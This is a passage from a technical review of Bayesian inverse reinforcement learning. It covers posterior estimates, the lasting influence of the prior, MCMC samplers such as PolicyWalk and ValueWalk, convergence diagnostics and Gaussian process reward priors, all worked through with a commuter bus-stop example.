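| MAP | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Choi and Kim describe MAP as consistently better than the posterior mean on both measures, weight error and lost return. With the Gaussian prior, this is true in all four problems for which they report both estimates, though the margin is often small. With the uniform prior, MAP had the larger weight error in all four and lost less return in three. The prior affected the weight error much more than the choice of estimate did. But Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same Gaussian they used as a prior, so the observer had the best possible prior. They also computed the mean by sampling and MAP by gradient ascent, so sampling error may account for part of the difference between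 the estimates.

In a simulated car race, small differences in the reward led to large differences in behaviour. The demonstrator's reward had a weight of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for high speed. The MAP estimate of the speed weight was 0.29 and the posterior mean was 0.32, both about three times too high. On average, the demonstrator finished in 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25 and the posterior-mean policy in 33. The posterior-mean policy took longest because it spent more time driving fast around the track.

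Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean because reward posteriors typically have several peaks. In the bus stop example, if the road reward has the Laplace prior with b = 1.5, the posterior has two peaks after the commuter has waited twice. One is at 0 and the other, only 3% lower, is at −1.4. The MAP estimate is therefore 0, which implies that she should walk, even though there is about a 67% probability that waiting is better. After she waits a third morning, the MAP estimate jumps to −2.1. The mean moves only from −1.9 to −2.5, and both values imply that she should wait.

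### Where the prior remains

More data usually make the prior less important, but only for aspects of the reward that affect the likelihood. Let u be those aspects and v everything else. Bayes' rule then gives

p(u,v|D) = p(u|D) p(v|u)

The demonstrations update u. Given u, the distribution of v is exactly what it was in the prior.

Potential shaping at the bus stop is an example. Suppose the observer knows everything except the reward for setting off on foot and the reward on the road. With unlimited data, the observer can learn that the setting-off reward plus 0.9 times the road reward equals −2.8, but not the value of either reward.

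With independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, the most probable division is about −1.5 for setting off and −1.4 for the road. With Laplace priors it is −2.8 and 0, so the commuter appears to strongly dislike setting off and be indifferent to the road. The Laplace prior favours the smallest sum of absolute rewards, which here means assigning all the negative reward to setting off, because setting off has a weight of 1 in the discounted total and the road only 0.9. This apparent difference in her tastes comes from the discount factor and the shape of the prior.

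States that the demonstrator never visits need more care, because avoiding a state can be informative. For instance, the commuter never entered the road, but her waiting was evidence against a high reward there.

Other states could not have influenced her behaviour. Suppose she is offered a bicycle for the first time. If the prior treats the rewards for cycling and walking along the road as independent, the posterior for cycling equals the prior, however many mornings she has been observed. If both rewards have Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and a correlation of 0.5, then learning that the reward for walking is −2 moves the expected cycling reward to −1 but reduces its standard deviation only to 1.7. This prediction depends on the assumed correlation, which cannot be tested by observing her at the stop.

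An approximate method may fail to preserve even the prior in states the demonstrations don't cover. Bajgar and colleagues fit their posterior with a neural network, which learns only from the states they supply. They recommend adding states from outside the demonstrations, so that training also compares the network's rewards with the prior there.

The observer therefore has to justify the prior with evidence from elsewhere, such as the preferences of earlier commuters. She can also repeat the analysis with different priors to see whether the decision changes. In the example with two unknown rewards, Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 2 give a 2% probability that walking is better during the roadworks, even after she has observed unlimited ordinary mornings. With a standard deviation of 4, the probability is 16%.

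## Sampling reward functions with Markov chain Monte Carlo

The bus stop example has only one or two unknown rewards, so an observer can compute the posterior by dividing the range into small steps and evaluating every combination. Larger problems have too many combinations for this. With ten possible values per state, a world of 20 states has 10²⁰ reward functions, and each needs its own forward planning. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew samples from the posterior, which gives a long list of reward functions in which more probable ones appear more often. The average of the list approximates the posterior mean, and the middle 90% of the values for one state approximates a 90% credible interval for that state's reward.

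### Propose, compare, accept or reject

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces such a list by a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step the algorithm proposes a reward R̃ near the current reward R and moves there with probability

min{1, p(R̃|D) / p(R|D)}

The algorithm always accepts a move to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. When it rejects a move, it adds the current reward to the list of samples again.

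By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p(D|R̃)p(R̃) divided by p(D|R)p(R). The normalizing constant p(D), a sum over all possible rewards, appears in both posteriors and cancels. (The softmax's sum over actions does not cancel.)

Suppose the commuter's road reward is a whole number from −5 to 5, all equally likely beforehand, and she has waited three mornings in a row. The walk is at −2, where the likelihood is 0.74³, or 0.41. A coin toss decides whether to propose −3 or −1. The likelihood is 0.67 at −3, so the walk always moves there if −3 is proposed. The likelihood is only 0.16 at −1, so the walk accepts that proposal with probability 0.16/0.41, or 39%.

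This rule works partly because walks that already follow the posterior continue to follow it. If 100 of these walks are at −3, then 61 are at −2. Half of the 61 propose −3 and all of these move, which makes about 30. Half of the 100 propose −2 and 61% of these move, which also makes about 30. Equal numbers move in each direction, a property called detailed balance, so the distribution stays the same. Because a walk can reach every value from every other, it also approaches this distribution from any starting point, though this may take a very long time.

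### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, adapts an earlier algorithm called GridWalk. It moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Choose a random reward vector on the grid and compute its optimal policy π by policy iteration.
2. Propose a neighbour by raising or lowering the reward of one random state by δ.
3. Under the proposed reward, compute the return from taking each action in each state and following π afterwards.
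4. If another action now beats π's choice in any state, run policy iteration, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy. Otherwise keep π.
5. Accept or reject the proposed reward, together with its policy, by the rule above. Return to step 2.

Step 3 takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. The values are (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, where T^π holds the transition probabilities under π, so raising one reward by δ adds δ times the corresponding column of the inverse matrix to the values. If π passes the check in step 4, these values are also optimal and the algorithm can skip planning.

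At the bus stop, suppose the current road reward is −2 and the policy is to wait. A proposal of −1 makes walking worth 6.2, less than the 6.4 for waiting, so waiting is still optimal. If the sampler accepts −1 and then proposes 0, walking is worth 7.1 and waiting is no longer optimal. Policy iteration starts from "wait" and needs to change only one action. Ramachandran and Amir expect this to be typical, since a small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy only slightly.

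These shortcuts reduce the computation per step but not the number of steps. A random walk of n moves typically covers a distance of only δ√n, so with δ = 0.1, one reward needs about 10,000 moves to change by 10 units. In a world of 1,000 states, the algorithm selects each reward about once every 1,000 steps, so this change takes about 10 million steps even if the algorithm accepts every proposal. A larger δ reduces the number of moves needed but, as Bajgar and colleagues note, large random jumps often lead to a high rejection rate.

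### The rapid-mixing theorem

A chain mixes rapidly if the number of steps it takes to get close to its target distribution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly if the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax and Rmax is of order 1/N, where N is the number of states. The chain then comes within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps.

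The proof uses a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan about densities whose logarithm is nearly concave. A concave function has no separate peaks for a walk to get stuck on. The result allows departures from concavity of up to κ but multiplies the number of steps by e^(2κ). The log-likelihood in the proof is a sum of optimal Q-values, which is not concave. For any fixed policy, however, the corresponding sum is linear in the rewards, and it falls short of the optimal one by at most

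κ = 2βnRmax / (1 − γ)

where n is the number of observed actions. The proof takes n to equal N. With Rmax = 1/N, the N cancels and κ stays constant as the problem grows. (The proof uses the 2007 likelihood, without the softmax's sum. Including the sum at most doubles κ.)

Rewards this small have very little effect on behaviour. With 1,000 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 0.001, all Q-values lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so a demonstrator with two actions picks the better one at most 50.5% of the time. One observed action is therefore almost no evidence for any reward over another. A thousand actions provide more evidence, but their log-likelihood varies by no more than a constant, however large N is, and this limited evidence is spread over N separate rewards. In large problems, the posterior for most states therefore stays close to the uniform prior, which is easy to sample.

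Ramachandran and Amir argue that the limit on Rmax is "not really a restriction", because one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing their mean without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards by a factor N while β stays fixed does change the posterior. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so this amounts to assuming a far less reliable demonstrator. Restoring the original posterior requires multiplying β by N, which makes κ grow in proportion to N and the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially.

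For ten states with Rmax = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, κ is 200 and the factor e^(2κ) is about 10¹⁷⁴. Even in the theorem's favourable case, with Rmax = 1/N, the constant factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. More demonstrations increase the factor, because κ is also proportional to n. These are upper bounds, so PolicyWalk may mix much faster in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this when the demonstrations are informative.

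### The 2007 experiments

The sampler PolicyWalk beat Ng and Russell's algorithm on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Ramachandran and Amir drew the true rewards from Gaussian distributions but gave PolicyWalk a uniform prior, so its success did not depend on having exactly the right prior. They measured reward error as the Euclidean distance from the true reward vector, which suits an algorithm that reports the posterior mean, because the mean minimizes the expected squared distance if the model is right. They also measured the return lost by the learned policy. This measure suits the posterior mean too, because they prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected loss under the posterior.

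Neither measure shows whether the samples represent the posterior. To check this, Ramachandran and Amir used a problem with 16 states. They selected the generated reward functions that had led the demonstrator to the same trajectory, and plotted their values at two arbitrary states next to the samples from PolicyWalk. The two sets of points looked very similar. This is encouraging, but the comparison was made by eye and covers only two of the 16 states. For the larger problems, the paper reports neither the length of the chains nor any test of convergence.

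### Signs of a chain that has not converged

The first samples depend on where the chain started. A chain that starts at a road reward of 5, where three mornings of waiting have a likelihood of about 0.00015, takes time to reach the plausible values. Users therefore discard the early samples, called burn-in.

The remaining samples are not independent, because each is at most one step from the last. Autocorrelation measures this dependence. If ρₖ is the correlation between samples k steps apart, then m samples contain about as much information about the mean as

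m / (1 + 2Σρₖ)

independent samples. This number is the effective sample size. Suppose neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99, which decays as 0.99ᵏ. Ten thousand samples are then worth about 50 independent ones. In the whole-number example, where the road reward has a posterior standard deviation of 1.4, the typical error of the estimated mean would be 0.2 instead of 0.014.

The R-hat diagnostic compares several chains with different starting points. For long chains it is approximately

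R-hat = √(1 + V/W)

where V is the variance of the chains' means and W is the average variance within a chain. If all chains explore the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. A common requirement is that it be below 1.01. If one chain hovers around −3 and another around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, R-hat is about 7. On a plot of reward against step number, such chains appear as separate bands. Other warning signs are long flat stretches, where the algorithm rejects nearly everything, and a slow drift that has not levelled off.

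Reward posteriors are prone to this problem because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the commuter example, the reward for setting off on foot and the reward on the road are both unknown. Observing a thousand ordinary mornings determines the first plus 0.9 times the second to within about 0.07, but not how the total divides between them, so the plausible pairs form a long, thin diagonal ridge. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, so every move leads off the ridge. From the top of the ridge, it practically never accepts a move when δ = 1, whereas when δ = 0.1 it accepts roughly 40% of moves but progresses slowly because each step is so small.

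Chains stuck at different points on this ridge would have a high R-hat for the road reward but an R-hat close to 1 for the total. That is acceptable for predicting her behaviour on ordinary mornings but not during the roadworks, so it makes sense to compute the diagnostics for the quantity the observer will use. Even a good R-hat doesn't guarantee that the chains have explored the whole posterior, since they may all have missed the same peak.

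Samplers can also include moves designed for such shapes. In *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes*, Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012) use parameter expansion, which adds redundant parameters so that the chain can move more freely. They describe this step as essential for good convergence.

### Sampling near the demonstrations

Demonstrations often cover a small part of a large world. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed concentrating the inference on states similar to those the demonstrator visited. This is meant to remove an inefficiency in PolicyWalk that Michini (2013) explains in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*. Changing the reward of a state far from the demonstrations hardly affects the likelihood, so PolicyWalk accepts almost every such proposal, and the estimates there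 "wander" without being informed by the data.

The modified algorithm gives each state a relevance between 0 and 1, based on its similarity to the visited states. When it picks a state, it proposes a change to that state's reward with probability equal to the relevance, and otherwise picks again. All rewards start at the most probable value under the prior. The second modification is a cooling schedule, which raises the acceptance ratio to a power that grows during the run.

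Michini tested both changes in a 15 × 15 gridworld of five rooms, using 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The demonstrator chose at random 5% of the time. The measure was the number of demonstrated actions that disagreed with the optimal policy for the current reward:

| Algorithm | Speed of convergence | Final disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | About 600 steps | About 500 |
| With cooling | About 3 times faster | About 500 |
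| With cooling and relevance | About 10 times faster | About half as many |

The last result is close to the best possible, since the demonstrator's random choices alone would produce about 190 disagreements with the true reward's policy. But 600 steps are far too few to explore a posterior over 225 rewards, because PolicyWalk would propose changing each reward fewer than three times on average. The experiment measures how soon a chain finds a reward that fits the demonstrations, which is closer to the length of the burn-in than to the time needed for reliable credible intervals.

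The modifications also change the distribution of the samples. In Michini's experiment, the power rose from 25 towards 45 over 1,000 steps. At a power of 25, the algorithm accepts a move to a reward 90% as probable as the current one only 7% of the time, compared with 90% in the unmodified algorithm. The samples therefore cluster around the posterior's peaks and understate the uncertainty.

In theory, relevance alone does not change the target distribution, as long as every state has some chance of being selected. In practice, rewards with very low relevance never move from their starting values. Michini's narrower setting gives a cell next to a single visited cell a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰. The samples for such a cell would show no uncertainty, although its true posterior may be as wide as the prior. Behavior can also provide evidence about the rewards of unvisited states. The commuter's waiting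 is evidence about the road reward, but a relevance measure that treated the road as unlike the stop would discard that evidence. Michini found a milder version of this trade-off, in which the narrower setting converged faster but ended with more disagreements than the wider one.

### Reusing solved problems

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, remove forward planning from the sampling loop altogether. They assume that the observer already has demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards are known. For example, doctors' notes may state the goals of earlier treatments. The likelihood of a new action under a candidate reward R then comes from what earlier demonstrators with similar rewards did:

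p̂(s,a|R) = Σ K((s,a),(sⱼ,aⱼ)) K′(R,Rⱼ) / Σ K′(R,Rⱼ)

The sums run over the training examples j. K and K′ are kernels, functions that are largest when their two arguments are equal and decrease as the arguments move apart. This technique is called conditional kernel density estimation.

Suppose the observer has equally long records of two earlier commuters, one with a road reward of −2 who waited on 74% of mornings and one with a road reward of +1 who waited on 29%. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 centered on a road reward of −1 gives them weights of 0.61 and 0.14, so the estimated chance of waiting at that reward is 66%. The Boltzmann model gives 54%. More commuters with rewards near −1, and a narrower kernel, would bring the estimate closer to the true frequency. The records must also come from the same environment, since commuters with the same rewards act differently when the bus service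 changes.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that, if the training rewards cover the reward space well enough, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that produce the demonstrator's behaviour as the training data and the new demonstrations both grow without limit. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

Covering the space of reward functions is difficult when there are many rewards to estimate. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with three training rewards, the posterior mean led the agent to the correct corner but was inaccurate for several other cells. Mandyam and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards, and for larger problems they estimate weights on a few features instead.

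The formula itself imposes a stricter limit, because with Gaussian kernels and Euclidean distances, k training rewards can provide evidence about at most k − 1 directions in the space of rewards. In a 2 × 2 gridworld, Mandyam and colleagues used the training rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The relative weight of the two tasks then depends only on the first state's reward minus the second's, so the posterior for the other two states should equal the uniform prior. But they report a posterior concentrated near the true reward in all four states. Something other than the published formula must explain this, perhaps additional training data or code that differs from the formula.

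Their test on a simulator of sepsis treatment does not have this problem, because it uses four training rewards to infer three weights. A neural network first compresses 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated actions, the method lost about as much return as AVRIL, a faster approximate method, or less, even when AVRIL used a prior fitted to the training tasks. Mandyam and colleagues did not run the original Bayesian algorithm on the simulator because it would have taken too much computation.

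## Sampling values or policies instead of rewards

PolicyWalk proposes a reward and then has to plan to evaluate how well it explains the demonstrations. ValueWalk, a sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead proposes a table of optimal Q-values and uses the inverse Bellman equation to calculate the reward that would produce them. This calculation takes a single pass through the table, with no planning.

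### One inversion

Take a world with two states and γ = 0.9. In s2, the only action loops back to s2. In s1, the agent can go to s2 or stay in s1. Suppose the sampler proposes Q-values of 10 for looping, 8.5 for going and 8 for staying. The best action is then worth 10 in s2 and 8.5 in s1, so the rewards are

R(s2, loop) = 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1

R(s1, go) = 8.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −0.5

R(s1, stay) = 8 − 0.9 × 8.5 = 0.35

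The sampler scores the rewards under the prior and the Q-values under the Boltzmann likelihood. With β = 1, these Q-values give a 62% chance of going. If the next proposal raises the Q-value of going to 9, the two rewards in s1 become 0 and −0.1, and the chance of going rises to 73%. With a standard normal prior on each reward and one observed "go", the new table is about 1.4 times as probable as the old one, so the sampler accepts it.

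The table must have as many free numbers as the reward function. The Q-values above imply different rewards for going and staying, so they are impossible if the reward depends only on the state. For state-only rewards, Bajgar and colleagues instead sample one value per state. State values of 10 and 8.5 give rewards of 1 and −0.5, so the Q-value of staying must be −0.5 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.15.

If a few feature weights determine the rewards of many states, almost no table of values corresponds to an allowed reward. This may be why, in their 2025 work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward but PolicyWalk in a more structured environment.

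### The determinant

Equal ranges of Q-values don't correspond to equal ranges of rewards. Raising the Q-value of looping in s2 by 1 raises the reward for looping by only 0.1, because the Q-value also counts all the later loops. To convert a prior density over rewards into one over Q-values, the sampler multiplies by a determinant that corrects for this stretching:

p(Q) = p(R) det(I − γP̄)

P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next if the agent always takes the best action in the next state. In the example, the determinant is 0.1 when going is the better action in s1 and 0.01 when staying is better. Bajgar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, a chain that satisfies detailed balance for the Q-values also satisfies it for the rewards.

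They add that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. In the two-state world, omitting it would make rewards that favour staying ten times too probable relative to those that favour going. The omission is harmless if the demonstrations leave little doubt about the optimal policy, because the determinant is then nearly the same for every plausible table and cancels in the acceptance ratio. With few demonstrations, keeping the determinant is safer.

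Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) had earlier modelled values directly in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, putting a prior on the value function instead of the reward. With a flat prior, the problem reduces to finding Q-values that make the demonstrated actions probable, which requires neither planning nor transition probabilities. But if we add 5 to both Q-values in s1, the likelihood stays the same while the reward for going rises from −0.5 to 4.5. ValueWalk's prior on rewards penalises this change, but a flat prior on values does not. Tossou and Dimitrakakis computed only a MAP estimate, not a posterior.

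### Following the gradient

Calculating rewards from Q-values also makes it easy to compute the gradient of the log posterior, which is the rate at which the log posterior changes with each Q-value. (The maximum in the Bellman equation has a kink where two actions tie, so ValueWalk replaces it with a smooth approximation.) At the original Q-values in the example, raising the Q-value of going increases the log posterior at a rate of 1.2 per unit, of which 0.8 comes from the prior and 0.4 from the observed action. PolicyWalk doesn't use the gradient and picks its direction at random.

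Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient to make long moves that still end at plausible values. It treats the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape, so that probable tables lie in the valleys, and simulates a frictionless puck sliding over it:

1. Start at the current Q-values and give the puck a random momentum.
2. Move it in many short steps. At each step, the gradient changes the momentum and the momentum changes the Q-values.
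3. Add the puck's height and kinetic energy to get its total energy H. Accept the end point with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}.

A perfect simulation would keep H constant, so the sampler would accept every end point. Simulating in short steps introduces small errors, which the final accept-or-reject step corrects. ValueWalk uses a version called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which ends the simulation when the path starts to turn back on itself.

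Hamiltonian Monte Carlo helps with shapes like the thin diagonal ridge in the commuter's two walking rewards, because it can move along the ridge. It has to calculate a gradient at every short step. A sampler that proposes rewards needs the optimal policy for each calculation, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes much less computation when the sampler proposes Q-values.

### Speed and accuracy in gridworlds

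Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with PolicyWalk-HMC, a version of PolicyWalk that makes Hamiltonian proposals. They measured the time each took to produce one effective sample, in seconds:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, Hamiltonian proposals alone make sampling about 13 times faster, and working with values makes it another 24 times faster. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. ValueWalk's time hardly grows between 36 and 144 states, but we can't assume that this continues, because the comparison covers only three sizes of one simple world.

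In the smallest gridworld, the process ends at a goal worth 10 in the top right corner, next to an unsafe cell worth −30. The observer sees 50 steps and has a normal prior with standard deviation 10 for each reward. The posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. The test compared each reward separately, so it can't show whether the samplers agree on how the rewards vary together. ValueWalk's R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward.

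Most of the posterior lay near the true rewards, including that of the unsafe cell, which the demonstrator never entered. The exception was the goal, whose reward could be positive or mildly negative. A demonstrator may hurry to a final state because she likes it or because she dislikes every other state. For example, if every other state has a reward of −2, staying away from the goal forever is worth −20, so ending the process at a goal worth −1 is far better. In the samples, the goal's reward is negative only when other rewards are negative too, a dependence that can't be seen from a credible interval for the goal's reward alone.

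The posterior for the unsafe cell's reward was strongly skewed, and some pairs of rewards were tightly correlated, with sharp limits on their ratio. AVRIL, the faster approximate method, uses a normal distribution with independent rewards, which fits such a posterior badly. The true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe cell were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's approximation.

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues judged approximate methods against ValueWalk in 100 random 64-state gridworlds, with 25 demonstrated steps in each. ValueWalk's 90% credible intervals contained 88.8% of the true rewards, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so it is close to calibrated but may be slightly overconfident.

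### Continuous states

When states are continuous, a finite table can't hold all the Q-values, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that computes a Q-value for any state and action. It then calculates rewards at a chosen set of points. Each reward requires the average value of the next state, which the sampler can estimate by drawing next states from a model of the environment.

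If the observer has only recorded trajectories, ValueWalk uses the one next state that actually followed:

R(s,a) ≈ Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)

The estimate is exact if every action has only one possible result, but waiting at the bus stop has two. For the commuter who dislikes walking, waiting has a Q-value of 6.4 and a true reward of −1. The formula gives a reward of −2.6 on a morning when the bus comes and 0.6 on a morning when it doesn't. These estimates average −1, but the prior is applied to each one separately. A normal prior centred on zero penalizes the square of the reward, which averages 3.7 for the estimates and is 1 for the true reward. The bus's unreliability therefore counts as evidence against these Q-values, and collecting data from more mornings doesn't remove the extra penalty.

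The continuous version also has no determinant, because the network's parameters don't correspond one-to-one with the rewards at the chosen points. Its samples therefore depend partly on the network's design, and the guarantee for finite problems doesn't apply.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three simulated control tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). They used the single-successor estimate and between 1 and 15 demonstrations. Both ValueWalk and AVRIL came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so. Its predictions of unseen demonstrations also improved steadily with more data. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, where they started out so poor that AVRIL typically gave the demonstrated action a probability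 of about 0.00005, even though there were only four possible actions.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train on one graphics processor, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. The apprentice chose the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples, without planning from the inferred reward, so the experiment supports the Q-values more directly than the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues see ValueWalk's main uses as checking faster methods and finding out what shape of distribution those methods should assume.

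### From policies to rewards

Another way to avoid planning inside the sampler is to infer the demonstrator's policy first. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, considered the softmax form awkward and hard to justify as a prior on policies, and preferred a prior on how much return the demonstrator's policy loses. Their method draws policies from a posterior based only on the demonstrated actions, then computes each sampled policy's loss under every candidate reward. It gives more weight to rewards under which these policies lose little. They prove that, for a finite set of candidate rewards, the sampling error in the inferred values shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sampled policies.

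Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this approach to groups whose members care about one another's rewards. They infer each agent's own reward and its altruism, the weight it gives to the rewards of the others. Planning is especially expensive here because each agent's best policy depends on everyone else's, so evaluating one proposed reward requires finding an equilibrium. Their second stage instead weights rewards by

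p(R|π) ∝ p(R) exp(−cΔ(π,R))

where the gap Δ measures how far the policy π is from optimal under R, and c sets how strictly the observer expects near-optimal behaviour.

Suppose years of observation have established that the commuter waits on 80% of mornings. The return she loses, Δ, is 0.33 if she dislikes walking and 1.13 if she enjoys it. With equal priors, the probability that she dislikes it is 69% when c = 1 and over 99.9% when c = 10. Observing more mornings would not change these probabilities, because her policy is already known, whereas under the Boltzmann likelihood each further morning would add evidence. The policy route therefore doesn't become overconfident merely because the dataset is large, but its confidence depends heavily on c.

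Villin and Dimitrakakis sample both policies and rewards with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. Each update moves the parameters x a short way up the gradient and adds noise:

x′ = x + (ε/2) ∇ log p(x|D) + √ε z

Here ε is the step size and z is a standard normal random number. Without the noise, the parameters would climb to a peak of the posterior. The method is "stochastic" because it can use a rough estimate of the gradient, such as one based on a single randomly chosen policy. Unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, this version has no accept-or-reject step, so errors from the finite step size remain in the samples.

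The method involves two further approximations. First, the weights for each policy need a normalizing constant, which Villin and Dimitrakakis treat as the same for all policies. In their tests it typically varied by less than 20%, though they estimated it from rewards close to the true ones. Second, their formula averages exp(−cΔ) over policies, but the published algorithm in effect averages Δ first, so it penalizes disagreement between policies more heavily than the stated posterior does. For example, if two equally plausible policies have gaps of 0 and 2 and c = 1, the formula gives a reward a weight of 0.57 and the algorithm gives it 0.37.

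They tested the method on random three-player games with 512 states, with demonstrations from four different groups of agents. Random guessing would give an altruism error of 1:

| Method | Error, four groups | Error, one group | Time, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first, softmax gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 384 s |
| Policy first, lost-value gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 684 s |
| Direct inference of rewards | 0.040 | 0.059 | 6,200 s |

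The softmax gap measures how far a policy is from a softmax over its own Q-values, which are much easier to compute than an equilibrium. The lost-value gap measures how much an agent could gain by changing its policy. With four groups, sampling policies with the softmax gap was faster and more accurate than direct inference, but direct inference was much more accurate with one group.

Villin and Dimitrakakis present their policy-based method as free of assumptions about rationality. However, the version that worked well measures distance from softmax behaviour, and the simulated agents followed softmax equilibrium policies. The results are good evidence that the method saves computation, but they don't show that it handles other kinds of demonstrator better.

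## Gaussian process priors for nonlinear rewards

If the prior treats every state's reward as independent, demonstrations give no information about the rewards of states that could not have influenced the demonstrator's choices. A weighted sum of features generalizes to such states, but is accurate only if the reward is linear in those features. A Gaussian process prior generalizes without assuming linearity by making states with similar features likely to have similar rewards.

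### Similar states, similar rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. When the function is a reward, the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. A function called the kernel gives the covariance of two rewards from the features x and x′ of their states. A common choice is

k(x,x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the prior. The relevance weight λᵢ determines how quickly the covariance falls as two states differ more in feature i. A feature with weight zero has no effect on the reward.

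Suppose the observer describes streets by a single feature, their level of traffic, with σ = 2 and a relevance weight of 1. The commuter's road has a traffic level of 1. At first the expected reward of every street is 0, with a standard deviation of 2. If the observer then learns that the road's reward is −2, the beliefs become:

| Street | Traffic | Correlation with the road | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
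|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Side street | 2 | 0.61 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| Main street | 4 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 2.0 |

The road is strong evidence about the side street but almost none about the main street. If the relevance weight were 0.1, traffic would matter less, and the expected rewards of the other two streets would be −1.9 and −1.3.

### Fitting the process to actions

In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the data are measurements of the function at several points, perhaps with normally distributed noise, and the posterior has a simple formula. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees only actions, and each action depends, through planning, on the rewards of all the states it could lead to. The likelihood of these actions isn't Gaussian, so the formula no longer applies.

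Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) proposed an approximate solution, GPIRL, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. GPIRL assumes a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with β = 1, so the likelihood of the actions is a softmax over soft Q-values. Fixing β is not very restrictive, because it learns σ, which sets the scale of the rewards.

The algorithm does not treat every state's reward as a separate unknown. It learns rewards only at a limited set of feature vectors, called inducing points, and derives all other rewards from them:

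1. Choose the inducing points and give them provisional rewards u.
2. Calculate the reward of every state as r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u. K_uu contains the covariances among the inducing points, and K_ru those between all states and the inducing points.
3. Find the soft Q-values for r and compute log P(D|r), the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions.
4. Add the log prior density of u and the kernel parameters.
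5. Adjust u, σ and the relevance weights together to increase the total, then return to step 2.

Step 2 contains the main approximation. Suppose the inducing points are the commuter's road, with a reward of −2, and the main street, with −4. The Gaussian process then predicts −1.7 for the side street, with a standard deviation of 1.6. An exact calculation would average the likelihood over all possible values of the side street's reward, but this integral has no closed form. GPIRL avoids the integral by setting the standard deviation to zero and using −1.7 as the reward.

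With θ for the kernel parameters, the algorithm maximizes the following total, up to a constant:

log P(D|r) − ½uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(θ)

The second term penalizes inducing rewards that are improbable under the kernel, such as very different rewards for similar states. The third penalizes kernels that allow complicated reward functions.

Maximizing over u and θ together creates a problem because a normal density becomes taller as it narrows. With one inducing reward of 0, its density is 0.2 if σ = 2 and about 400 if σ = 0.001. The algorithm could therefore raise the total without limit by setting all rewards to zero and shrinking σ. In regression, the measured values prevent this. Integrating over u would also prevent it, because the result would be the probability of the observed actions, which cannot exceed 1.

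Levine and colleagues instead add a prior, −½ tr(K_uu⁻²), that heavily penalizes kernels under which σ is close to zero or one inducing reward almost determines another. They also treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, so that two points can't become exact duplicates when the features that distinguish them lose their weight. A further penalty, Σ log(λᵢ + 1), pushes the relevance weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

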